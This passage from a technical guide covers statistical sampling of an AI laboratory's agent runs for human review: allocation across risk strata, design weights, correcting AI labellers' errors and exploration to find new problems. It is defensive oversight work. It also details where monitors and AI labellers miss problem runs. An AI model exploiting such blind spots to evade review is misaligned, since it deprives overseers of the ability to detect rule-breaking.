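Neyman allocation requires the problem rates, which the laboratory is trying to estimate, but rough guesses are usually good enough. When a rate is small, S_h is roughly proportional to its square root, so guessing 0.4% for stratum A instead of the true 0.1% only doubles S_h. The formula would then give A about 149 reviews instead of 118, and the variance would be about 12% higher than the minimum.

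A pilot sample can improve the guesses. If the laboratory spends its first week on 50 reviews in each stratum, it can expect seven or eight finds in D and two in C, enough for a rough estimate of both rates. But it has a 78% chance of finding nothing in B and a 95% chance in A. For those two strata, it will have to combine the pilot results with a prior guess, perhaps based on past incidents or automated monitors.

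The combination can be a weighted average. If reviewers find *x* problem runs in *n* reviews, and the laboratory treats its prior guess p₀ as worth *m* reviews, the estimate is

p = (x + m × p₀) / (n + m)

With a prior guess of 0.2% worth 250 reviews, no finds in 118 reviews gives an estimate of 0.14%, close to the true rate. The choice of *m* matters when finds are this rare. A common textbook correction adds one imaginary find and one clean review to the data, which would put A's estimated rate at 0.83%. If the other rates were correct, A would then get 161 of the 200 reviews.

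### The trap of a stratum with no finds

Without such a correction, estimating each stratum's rate from its own sample can end reviews of that stratum. Under Neyman allocation, reviewers have an 89% chance of finding nothing in A in a given week and an 86% chance in B. When they find nothing in a stratum, its estimated p_h is zero, so S_h is zero too, and the formula gives that stratum no further reviews.

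In about three weeks out of four, this would happen to both A and B. The next week's 200 reviews would then all go to C and D, with about 137 for C and 63 for D. Without reviews in A and B, the laboratory could never correct the two zeros. If A's rate rose tenfold to 1%, A would have 170 problem runs a week, nearly twice as many as the whole laboratory had before, and the sample would include none of them.

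The reported margin of error would make this worse because it also depends on the estimated S_h, so a stratum with no finds appears to add no uncertainty. The estimate would therefore look more precise when the laboratory stopped checking 95% of its runs.

Even after pooling four weeks of results, with 472 reviews in A, there is still a 62% chance of no finds. A minimum sample size for each stratum is more dependable than pooling because it applies whatever the earlier results were. Hidiroglou also recommends a minimum number of units in each sampled stratum, though his reason is that some businesses fail to respond. He also recommends a maximum weight to limit the effect of outliers.

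The minimum number of reviews per stratum should be large enough to detect a change that matters. Two reviews per stratum are enough to estimate the sampling error, but they would almost never include a problem run from A. Suppose the laboratory wants a 95% chance of finding at least one problem run in A within four weeks if A's problem rate rises to 1%. By the formula for finding at least one problem run, it needs 299 reviews, or about 75 a week. This minimum would also act as a random floor, since every run in A would keep an inclusion probability of at least 0.44%.

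A laboratory can also learn the rates while it samples, using the bandit methods covered in "Learning where to look from cases already reviewed", but these methods can fail in the same way unless they keep exploring.

### Whole numbers and uncertain budgets

Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers. In the example it gives 118.5, 31.1, 34.6 and 15.8, which round to 119, 31, 35 and 16 and add up to one review too many. Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, points out that rounding also doesn't guarantee the lowest variance, and that the formula can assign more reviews to a stratum than it has items. With harm weights of 1, 2, 50 and 50 and a budget of 1,000 reviews, for example, it would assign 292 reviews to the 200 runs in D.

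Wright's algorithms avoid these faults by assigning reviews one at a time. Raim (2025), in *allocation*, a guide to software based on them, sets out the steps:

1. Give each stratum its minimum number of reviews.
2. For each stratum that is still below its maximum, calculate N_hS_h / √(n_h(n_h + 1)), where n_h is the number of reviews it has so far.
3. Give the next review to the stratum with the highest value.
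4. Repeat until all the reviews have been used.

The square of the value in step 2 is exactly how much the next review would reduce the variance. In the example, the 35th review in C reduces it by 20.65 and the 119th in A by 20.56, so the review goes to C instead of A, and the final allocation is 118, 31, 35 and 16. The step also explains the zero-estimate trap, because if S_h is zero, the value is zero however large the stratum is, and the stratum never gets more than its minimum.

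*The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions* (Wright, 2012) shows that dividing a sample among strata is the same mathematical problem as dividing the 435 seats of the US House of Representatives among 50 states. For most samples, the exact method is only slightly better than ordinary rounding, and according to the post *Neyman Allocation, only exact*, it makes no real difference in practice. Its main advantage for a laboratory is that it makes it easy to set a minimum and maximum for each stratum. The free *stratallo* package on CRAN can also enforce minimums or maximums, but not both at once.

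Kadane addressed a different problem in an audit of a government database. The auditors could guess how long items in one stratum would take relative to another, but not how long it would actually take to find the paper records behind each item. Their time estimates could easily have been wrong by a factor of two, and possibly by five. A fixed plan would have either taken too long or left time unused.

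His solution is an ordered list of reviews that the auditors can stop at any point. It starts with one item from each stratum, then always adds the item that reduces the variance most per unit of cost. In the invented week, with equal costs, the first four reviews after the initial ones go to A, the fifth to C and the sixth to B. Stratum D doesn't get a second review until A has had 11. Wherever the auditors stop, no other division that costs the same or less would give a lower variance. The order doesn't change if all the costs are twice as high as expected.

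The guarantee applies only to the money actually spent. *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) gives an example in which ordinary rounding produces a sample that costs $56 on a budget of $55. Kadane's list stops at $47, because the next item would cost $9. Another division uses the full $55 and has about 15% lower variance. A laboratory with time left over should therefore check whether a different division would use it better.

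For the list to work, the order of runs within each stratum must be random, and the decision to stop must not depend on what the reviewers find. Kadane warns that results are no longer valid if people look ahead at the next items and use what they expect to find to decide whether to continue. His analysis also excludes cases where items with errors take longer to check, which is likely with problem runs. A laboratory that stops when the week's hours run out would then tend to read fewer runs in weeks with more problems. Fixing the number of reviews in advance and finishing every one avoids this, but requires some overtime.

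### Compromise allocations

Small departures from the Neyman allocation barely increase the standard error of the estimate, which is why statisticians call the optimum "flat". A laboratory can therefore move some reviews to strata where it expects more finds. If the invented laboratory moves 20 reviews from A to D, the standard error of the count rises only from 63 to 66, but expected finds rise from 4.1 to 7.1.

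INSEE, the French statistical institute, often averages the Neyman allocation with a proportional one, in which each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the population. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, writing in Statistics Canada's journal, studied how far a survey could move towards the proportional allocation before precision began to fall sharply. They tested several mixtures on total turnover and on the number of businesses in the Paris region, which was not correlated with turnover.

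| Allocation | Weight on proportional | Standard error, turnover (€ billion) | Standard error, Paris-region businesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 100% | 24.7 | 10.7 |
| Edge of the flat region | 64% | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Simple average | 50% | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Neyman | 0% | 9.8 | 17.9 |

The mixture at the edge of the flat region was somewhat less precise on turnover than Neyman allocation, but far more precise than proportional allocation. On the unrelated question, it was nearly as precise as proportional allocation. The edge was chosen partly by eye from a graph, so the 64% is specific to that data and can't guide a laboratory's choice. The simple average also did well on both measures.

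An AI laboratory would face the same trade-off if it used one sample to answer several questions, because a division designed to measure serious harm is poor at measuring a fault that is spread evenly. Suppose 10% of runs in every stratum, 2,000 in all, carry a wrong access label. The standard error of the estimated total would be about 420 with a simple random sample, 480 with Neyman allocation and 870 with severity weights.

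Averaging the Neyman and severity-weighted allocations gives 77 reviews to stratum A (just above its minimum of 75), 20 to B, 71 to C and 32 to D. Reviewers would find about 7.8 problem runs a week. The standard error would be 72 for the count, 223 for the weighted total and about 600 for the wrong labels. This average is a better default than either allocation alone for a laboratory that wants both a prevalence estimate and a good chance of catching serious problems.

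## Drawing runs with unequal chances and estimating the whole

When reviewers read some strata at higher rates than others, the share of problem runs in the sample no longer matches the share among all the week's runs. Suppose the invented laboratory uses the severity-weighted division of 36, 10, 106 and 48 reviews, and reviewers find 0, 0, 4 and 7 problem runs. The sample then has 11 problem runs in 200, or 5.5%. Applying that rate to all 20,000 runs gives an estimate of 1,100 problem runs, about twelve times the true number of 89.

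### Design weights

To correct for the oversampling, the laboratory weights each find by the number of runs its run represents. This number, the *design weight*, is one divided by the run's inclusion probability.

| Stratum | Runs | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Finds | Estimated problem runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: isolated, familiar, cheap | 17,000 | 36 | 0.2% | 472 | 0 | 0 |
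| B: isolated, high compute or unfamiliar | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C: network or credential access | 800 | 106 | 13.3% | 7.5 | 4 | 30 |
| D: such access plus an unfamiliar method | 200 | 48 | 24% | 4.2 | 7 | 29 |
| All runs | 20,000 | 200 | | | 11 | 59 |

The weighted estimate is about 59. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

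The sum is over the reviewed runs, yᵢ is 1 for a problem run and 0 for any other, and πᵢ is the inclusion probability. A problem run in stratum D adds 4.17 to the estimate in 24% of draws and nothing in the rest, so it adds 1 on average. Every other problem run on the list also adds 1 on average, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased and averages 89 over many draws. It is unbiased even if the strata were poorly chosen, as long as every run had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

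The estimate for a single week can still be far off. Strata A and B contain 27 problem runs, but in 92% of weeks reviewers will find none of them, and the estimate in those weeks averages 62. In the other 8% it rises by at least 200, which brings the average across all weeks up to 89.

The usual margin of error does little to reveal this. The standard error calculated from these 11 finds is about 17, which gives a 95% interval of 27 to 92, but the design's true standard error is 101. Strata A and B again seem to add no uncertainty because reviewers found no problems in them. However, 36 clean reviews are compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 8% of stratum A, or about 1,360 runs, being problem runs. A laboratory should report that upper limit beside the estimate.

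### Large weights and effective sample size

If reviewers had found one problem run in stratum A, the estimate would have risen by 472, from 59 to about 530. This could happen without any change in the week's runs, because A always has 17 problem runs and reviewers occasionally draw one.

Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* summarises how much precision a sample loses because its weights are unequal:

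effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the design weight of each reviewed run. If all weights are equal, the formula gives the number of reviews. For the severity-weighted sample it gives 47, so when a fault is unrelated to the strata, the 200 reviews provide the same precision as 47 random ones. Severity weights therefore roughly doubled the standard error for wrong access labels, as cutting a random sample from 200 to 47 would.

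Kish's measure is less useful for faults that the strata predict. By this measure, the Neyman allocation has an effective sample size of 154, but it estimates the number of problem runs as precisely as a random sample of about 430 would, because many of the problem runs found come from strata with small weights. A laboratory should therefore use the measure as a warning about large weights and calculate the standard error separately for each quantity it reports.

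The laboratory could also cap the weights after the draw. At the invented rates, counting each problem found in stratum A as 200 instead of 472 would reduce the standard error from 101 to 61 and make the estimate only 10 too low on average. But if the number of problem runs in A rose tenfold, to 170, the capped estimate would be too low by about 98 on average. The cap would hide more than half of the increase the laboratory most needs to notice. It is safer to prevent large weights before the draw by giving low-risk runs a higher chance of selection.

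### A risk weight for every run

Stratified sampling gives every run in a stratum the same chance of selection. A laboratory with a detailed risk score can instead base each run's chance on its own score, so that two runs in stratum C with scores of 3 and 6 have different chances. This avoids arguments about where to draw the boundaries between strata, but it makes the estimate depend on thousands of individual scores, some of which will be badly wrong.

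Suppose each run's score is its predicted percentage chance of being a problem run, and the scores match the true rates in the four strata, which are 0.1%, 0.5%, 4% and 15%. The scores of all 20,000 runs then add up to 8,900. If the laboratory allocates its 200 reviews in proportion to the scores, a run with a score of 15 has an inclusion probability of 200 × 15 / 8,900, or 34%. A run that the model mistakenly scores at 0.001 has an inclusion probability of about 0.002% and a design weight of 44,500. If reviewers drew that run and found a problem, the estimated number of problem runs would exceed the total number of runs in the week.

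A mixture rule prevents this by drawing part of the sample uniformly:

qᵢ = (1 − e) rᵢ / Σr + e / N

Here rᵢ is the run's risk score, N is the number of runs and e is the share of the sample that the laboratory draws without regard to risk. With n reviews, the inclusion probability is n × qᵢ. If this reaches 1, the laboratory always reviews the run and applies the rule to the rest. The mixture rule keeps qᵢ from falling below e/N, so the design weight can't exceed (N/n) / e, which is 1/e times the weight of N/n that every run has under uniform sampling. With e at 0.25, the mis-scored run's weight falls from 44,500 to 397.

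| Share drawn uniformly (e) | Largest possible weight | Expected finds | Standard error of the count |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | no limit | 13.1 | 94 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 10.1 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7.0 | 67 |
| 1 (uniform) | 100 | 0.9 | 94 |

The top and bottom rows have the same standard error, so even with correct scores, selecting runs in proportion to their risk estimates the number of problem runs no more precisely than ignoring risk. Selecting in proportion to the square root of the predicted chance of a problem lies between these two methods and is the most precise choice. It reproduces the Neyman allocation almost exactly, with a standard error of 64 and 4.2 expected finds. Selecting in proportion to the full score makes sense for a laboratory that mainly wants to find problem runs.

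The uniform share e also keeps the variance from being much more than 1/e times that of a random sample, however wrong the scores are. With e at 0.5, the standard error stays below about 133. The uniform share is therefore another form of the random floor, and 0.5 is a sensible starting value for a laboratory that hasn't yet tested its risk model.

Some sampling software allows the same run to come up more than once. For such draws Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz had published an estimator in 1943:

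estimated total = (1/m) Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

The sum covers all m draws, and a run drawn twice counts twice. When each run has a small chance of selection, the two estimators give nearly the same answer. When high-risk runs have a 34% chance, repeated draws would waste reviews, so the laboratory should draw without repeats and use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used individual risk weights every day for over a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which gives each item *j* the weight

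wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the number of views the item received that day, sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. Items without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sampling frame.

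Pinterest includes views in the weight because it estimates the share of views that went to violating content. A laboratory that only wants to count runs would leave views out. To estimate total harm, it could replace views with the expected harm of a problem run.

A day's content can include tens of millions of items, so Pinterest selects the sample as the records stream past:

1. For each item, draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
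2. Calculate the key −log(U) / w.
3. Keep the *m* items with the smallest keys.
4. Store the largest key in the final sample, τ. An item's inclusion probability is then approximately 1 − exp(−wτ).

If U = 0.5 for two items, the one with a weight of 1 gets a key of 0.69 and the one with a weight of 10 gets a key of 0.069, so the heavier item is more likely to stay in the sample.

This would suit a laboratory whose runs finish throughout the week, but a run in the sample on Monday can drop out by Friday as runs with smaller keys finish, and by then someone may have reviewed it. The laboratory could instead fix τ in advance and review every run whose key falls below it. Reviewers could then start immediately, but the number of reviews would vary from week to week, typically staying within 14 of a target of 200.

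The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection. A separate language model, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed, decides whether the item breaks the rules, and people check a random sample of its decisions. A laboratory needs the same separation. If one monitor both set the risk scores and judged the sampled runs, a kind of problem it didn't recognise would be unlikely to enter the sample and would pass as clean if it did.

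When Pinterest updates the model behind the scores, it estimates prevalence with both the old and the new scores, and sometimes also with sampling by views alone. The design weights cancel the effect of the scores, so the estimates should agree within their margins of error, though some intervals may be wider than others. This test takes little effort, and a laboratory could run it whenever it changes a triage signal. A gap larger than the margins of error would suggest an error in the recorded probabilities.

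Some of the results come from real use and others from a simulation:

| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production, one year of daily samples | Views × risk score, versus views alone | 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share of violating items in the sample, in three policy areas |
| Production | Estimates before and after updates to the score model | Modest changes in interval width, no shifts in level |
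| Simulation, 10,000 labels | γ raised from 0 to 1 | Interval about 46% narrower |
| Simulation, 10,000 labels | γ raised from 1 to 4 | Interval 2.9 times as wide, though 20% of the sample was violating |
| Simulation, 10,000 labels | Scores made much less accurate | Interval 63% wider, bias below 0.3% of the true value |

Risk scores put far more violating content in the production sample, but the production figures can't confirm that the estimates are correct, because nobody knows the true prevalence on Pinterest and the company keeps its absolute figures confidential. The evidence on bias therefore comes from the simulation, in which Dobi and colleagues generated 300,000 items and knew which ones were violations.

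The simulation at γ = 4 best shows the danger of sampling mainly to find violations. One in five sampled items was a violation, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels, and a few very large weights dominated each estimate. The constant ε, which is added to every score, was only 0.000001, too small to help. At γ = 1, adding a constant is equivalent to the mixture rule, and with an average score of about 0.2, this ε corresponds to an e of 0.000005. That keeps every item's chance of selection above zero but barely limits the weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violating items, subject to a minimum effective sample size.

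Pinterest also has far more data than a laboratory would. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each policy area, and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. At 200 reviews a week, even the mixture with e at 0.5 has a standard error three-quarters as large as the number it estimates. When an alert fires at Pinterest, experts recheck the violating items that most influenced the estimate before anyone accepts the change. This check would be more useful in a small sample than in a large one. A laboratory should do the same with any problem run it finds in stratum A before it reports that the number of problem runs has jumped by several hundred.

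### The objection that AI can read every run

Pinterest can label so many items because a language model does most of the reading. A laboratory could have AI read all 20,000 runs, which seems to make sampling unnecessary. OpenAI's monitor already reads nearly all of the company's internal coding traffic. According to IT Brief UK, the small part it misses comes mainly from custom or local setups.

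By labelling every run, AI can remove the error from reading only some of them, but not the error in the labels, which can be much larger when problems are rare. For example, an AI labeller might catch 80% of problem runs (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flag 1% of the others (its *false positive rate*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem runs | 71 | 18 | 89 |
| Other runs | 199 | 19,712 | 19,911 |
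| All runs | 270 | 19,730 | 20,000 |

The labeller flags 1.35% of runs, three times the true prevalence. About 74% of its flags are wrong because the 1% false positive rate applies to 19,911 runs, while the 80% detection rate applies to only 89. Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare, so Pinterest writes its labelling instructions mainly to reduce them.

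The flags are still very useful. If people read 200 of the 270 flagged runs at random, they would find about 53 problem runs, compared with 30 from reading all of stratum D. But they would learn nothing about the 18 problem runs that the labeller missed.

A better labeller strengthens the objection. With 95% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 105 runs, 85 of them problem runs. People could read every flagged run and have 95 reviews left. Only four or five problem runs would remain among the 19,895 unflagged ones, so sampling to find more of them would hardly be worthwhile. But the laboratory would have to know the labeller was this good, and 95 clean reviews of unflagged runs would be compatible with as many as 620 missed problem runs. Accurate AI labels change the purpose of the human sample from finding problem runs to checking the labeller, and a very good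 labeller takes more reviews to check.

Statisticians have long used *two-phase sampling*, which combines a cheap, fallible measurement of every item with an expensive, accurate measurement of a sample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites 1970 work in which Tenenbein chose the size of each phase by weighing cost against precision. In the laboratory's version, AI first labels every run, and people then review a random sample drawn with known inclusion probabilities.

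The human sample has to include unflagged runs. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI labels in social science, explains that misses are hard to find because they are a tiny part of a very large group, so someone reading at random sees almost only correct labels. It recommends sampling both groups and concentrating the unflagged reviews where misses are likely. In the invented week, if the labeller misses 20% of problem runs in every stratum, about 12 of the 18 misses are among the 940 or so unflagged runs in C and D. The laboratory could concentrate its unflagged reviews there and keep a minimum rate of random review elsewhere, in case the labeller is worse at recognising problems in stratum A.

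### Correcting for label errors

If the laboratory knows how often its labeller is wrong, it can correct the count without deciding which flags are false. The flagged share is made up of problem runs that the labeller caught and other runs that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

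θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (1.352% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) is 0.445%, the true prevalence.

When problems are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate, f. Assuming a rate of 0.8% gives an estimate of 139 problem runs, 1.2% gives 38, and 1.4% gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but a laboratory that reported zero problem runs on this basis would be treating a failed correction as evidence that there were no problems.

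Measuring f precisely requires many human checks. If people check 200 runs at random, the standard error of f is about 0.7 percentage points. This alone gives the corrected count a standard error of about 180, compared with 94 for a plain random sample that ignored the AI labels. People would have to check nearly 10,000 harmless runs to measure f to within 0.1 points. Dobi and colleagues therefore base the size of their validation samples on the number of non-violating items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide a set of human labels between the two kinds of item to shorten the final interval.

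To estimate sensitivity, the laboratory has to find problem runs that the labeller missed. If people read only flagged runs, they will find only the problem runs that the labeller caught, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Very low sensitivity also makes the correction unstable. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), intervals can widen sharply as r − f approaches zero. At a sensitivity of 20%, for example, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by more than five.

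*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where the method failed completely. An AI judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with an agent that handled transactions. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, so a monitor that flags almost nothing is not evidence that runs are clean.

The error rates must also be measured on runs like those being counted. If hard cases are more common among high-risk runs, error rates from a convenient set of old examples will be misleading. Pinterest draws its validation items from the same daily sample and applies the same weights to avoid this problem. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the invented week, the false positive rate is about three-quarters of the measured prevalence, so the laboratory could not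 publish its AI count without a correction.

### Choosing which AI labels people check

The laboratory can avoid estimating r and f separately by correcting the AI count with the errors that people find. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, starts with the AI's total and adds the average difference between human and AI labels in a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend it to unequal probabilities. For a total, their estimator is

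estimated total = Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers the AI labels fᵢ of all runs and the second covers only the runs that people reviewed.

Suppose people review 33 of the 270 runs the AI flagged and 167 of the unflagged runs. They confirm nine flags and find no problems among the unflagged runs. Each of the 24 false flags represents about 8.2 flagged runs, so the laboratory subtracts 196 from the AI's total of 270 and estimates that 74 runs have problems. Each problem run found among the unflagged reviews would have added 118 to the estimate.

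Like the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, this one is unbiased no matter how bad the AI labels are. Its precision depends on which runs people check, and Zrnic and Candès show that the best inclusion probabilities are proportional to the expected size of the AI's error. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteomics, the method needed up to about 80% fewer human labels than a conventional random sample. They also found that a model could be confident and wrong, which produces the same very large weights as a mis-scored run. They address this with the mixture rule, making half of the selection uniform by default when labels arrive one at a time.

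Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show this failure in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. When they trained a model on only a small part of a post-election survey, choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them uniformly. Their newer method estimates the best mixture of the two from data and allows for errors in that estimate. In theory it does at least as well as uniform sampling, but the proof applies to large samples and assumes the laboratory can learn where its model goes wrong. With a few finds a week, a fixed uniform share is easier to defend.

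Simpler methods can do better still. The table compares ways to use 200 human reviews in the invented week, with the labeller from the earlier example.

| Use of the AI labels | Standard error of the count |
|---|---:|
| None, random sample | 94 |
| Random sample, full correction of the AI count | 146 |
| Random sample, AI labels given the best weight (0.26) | 83 |
| Two strata, flagged and not flagged, with Neyman allocation | 50 |

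Fully correcting the AI count works worse than ignoring the AI labels, because the many false flags add more noise than the correctly flagged problem runs remove. PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, helps a little by reducing the weight on the AI labels to suit their accuracy. Using the flags to form strata helps much more, and reviewers would also find about nine problem runs a week. But in 86% of weeks they would find no missed problem runs in the unflagged stratum, so the stratified estimate's apparent precision needs the same caution as before.

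*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) stratifies the items and corrects the AI labels separately in each stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much stratification and correction each contribute, using existing human judgments of chatbot answers and of 19 question-answering systems. After they divided the items into ten strata by AI score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the strata had already captured most of the information in the scores.

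Allocating more labels to the strata where the AI's judgments seemed uncertain had much less predictable effects, ranging from a 50% reduction in error to a 72% increase across the 19 systems. In one of the worst cases, the AI rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly correct, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 human labels to five. People judged only 77% of those answers correct. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with strata based on score and sampling each in proportion to its size.

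That advice only partly fits the laboratory. They labelled a quarter of all items and measured mostly common outcomes, while the laboratory reviews 1% of its runs and looks for something rare. A proportional sample would include fewer than three of the 270 flagged runs. The warning about confident scores still applies, and so does a finding about pilots. When Liu and colleagues used early labels to set the allocation and then pooled all the labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Adaptive Bin Sampling, covered in "Learning where to look from cases already reviewed", is one attempt to use the same reviews for both learning and estimation.

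Several newer designs adapt the human sample to particular weaknesses in the labels. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) has three language models label descriptions of government spending, forms six strata from their votes, and samples within each stratum in proportion to the money involved. People also check the 71 largest research grants and commitments. A laboratory could likewise form strata from disagreements among several monitors. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) chooses which items people label according to the quantity being estimated, so a sample for estimating prevalence would differ from one for comparing two agent models.

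All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points higher on F1 than a single reviewer, so one person's verdict is not fully reliable. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds a third phase to address this. An automated score covers every item, two people label a random sample, and an adjudicator settles a random part of that sample, including some cases where the two agree. For the invented laboratory, a second reading of 20 runs a week would take up a tenth of its review capacity. It would catch a careless reviewer but not a mistake that people and AI both make, which "When the signal misses what it is meant to catch" covers.

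## Learning where to look from cases already reviewed

The risk scores used so far could come from guesses, past incidents or a fixed monitor. A laboratory will also want to learn from its own reviews, so that finding a problem in one run this week raises the chance of review for similar runs next week. Tax authorities, customs offices and banks have long used past investigations the same way. When researchers replayed such systems on old records, some produced large gains, but one ended up no better than picking at random.

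### The feedback loop

Most of these systems work in a loop. A model scores every new case, investigators examine the highest-scoring ones, and their findings become training data for the next version of the model. The weakness is that these findings are *selective labels*, which exist only for the cases the model scored highest. If the model gives a new kind of fraud a low score, nobody examines it, and the next version's training data contains no evidence that the score was wrong.

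*Delayed labels* are answers that arrive after the model has made more selections. *Exploration* means examining cases to learn from them, even when others look more suspicious, while *exploitation* means examining the most suspicious ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists the trade-off between the two and the bias in selected labels among the field's open problems. It also distinguishes two reasons an old model stops working: honest customers change their habits, and fraudsters change theirs to avoid detection.

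Treating every unreviewed case as clean can put false labels in the training data. If the invented laboratory sent all 200 reviews to stratum D and labeled every other run clean, it would mislabel the other 59 problem runs. The model would learn that runs in strata A, B and C never have problems.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines how insurers use past investigations to choose which claims to investigate next. It shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can make learning inconsistent, so the model's estimates may never converge on the truth, however many claims the insurer investigates. The paper proposes a randomised rule that favours suspicious claims but sometimes selects others.

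More exploration makes reviewers more likely to find a new kind of problem early. Suppose a new agent model starts to produce 100 problem runs a week in stratum A, all of which the risk model scores as harmless. If reviewers read 180 runs chosen by score and 20 chosen at random from the rest each week, they have a 33% chance of reading at least one of the new problem runs within four weeks. With the minimum of 75 random reviews a week in stratum A, the chance is 83%.

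### Late answers in card fraud

Banks learn about many frauds only when a customer complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay on a real detection system. The bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. If a bank retrained its model after one day and treated every unreported payment as genuine, it would mislabel the fraud on about 70% of newly compromised cards.

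Some useful evidence arrives before the label. More than 90% of the compromised accounts had another transaction within a day, and a bank can use that transaction to reassess the first. A laboratory could likewise rescore a run when later runs in the same campaign finish.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, lists late labels among the main difficulties, along with changing behaviour and the rarity of fraud. An earlier study by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) tested how a bank should use its two sources of labels. Investigators give quick feedback on the few transactions that triggered an alert, while labels for the many others arrive days later. The researchers compared pooling all the labels in one model with training a separate model on each source and combining their scores. On two real datasets, keeping the sources separate substantially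 raised the share of alerts that were real frauds. The researchers attribute this to a faster reaction to change, and further tests on data with artificial changes on specific days supported that explanation.

Investigators' feedback covers only the transactions that someone chose to check. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore proposes using part of the investigators' time for exploratory checks. It also combines a model trained on their feedback with one trained on labels that arrive later, using an adjustable weight. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* describes a method that groups transactions with similar expected results and uses an algorithm to set how often to explore each group. This method found more fraud than commonly used fixed models, especially when simulated fraudsters changed their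 behaviour to avoid detection.

A laboratory also has fast and slow labels. Reviewers' verdicts arrive within days, while other problems surface much later, like the January 2026 incident that Anthropic's July search missed. Keeping the two apart makes sense for the same reason as in banking. However, a bank eventually hears about many of the frauds it missed because cardholders read their statements. If an agent breaks a rule in an unreviewed run, there may be nobody to complain, so the label may never arrive. Customs offices have a similar problem, because they rarely learn what was in the containers they didn't open.

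### Customs inspections with some exploration

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used unusually complete data from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly all imports, so it could simulate any selection rule on past imports and show what the rule would have found. The simulation started with a month of training data, then cut the inspection rate from 100% to 10% over several weeks and retrained the model every week on the items it had selected.

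One version always inspected the items with the highest fraud scores. The other chose 90% of its inspections that way and 10% at random. The table shows the extra duty each version collected near the end of the simulation, as a share of the maximum possible from the same number of inspections.

| Country | Fully targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---:|---:|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
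| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, trade patterns changed quickly. The fully targeted system kept selecting familiar importers, and its 410,949 inspections covered only 1,392 importers. A mixed system made the same number of inspections, but its 41,100 exploratory ones reached 8,744 importers, and their results led it to spread its targeted inspections across 7,944. Of the items that only the mixed system's targeting picked, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the fully targeted system picked, which was below the country's average of 8.2%.

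One importer in the data had made 59 declarations over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory check then caught a fraud worth $71 in extra tax, and the retrained model later caught larger ones. Kim and colleagues found that the mixed system inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern, 74 of whom the fully targeted system also inspected.

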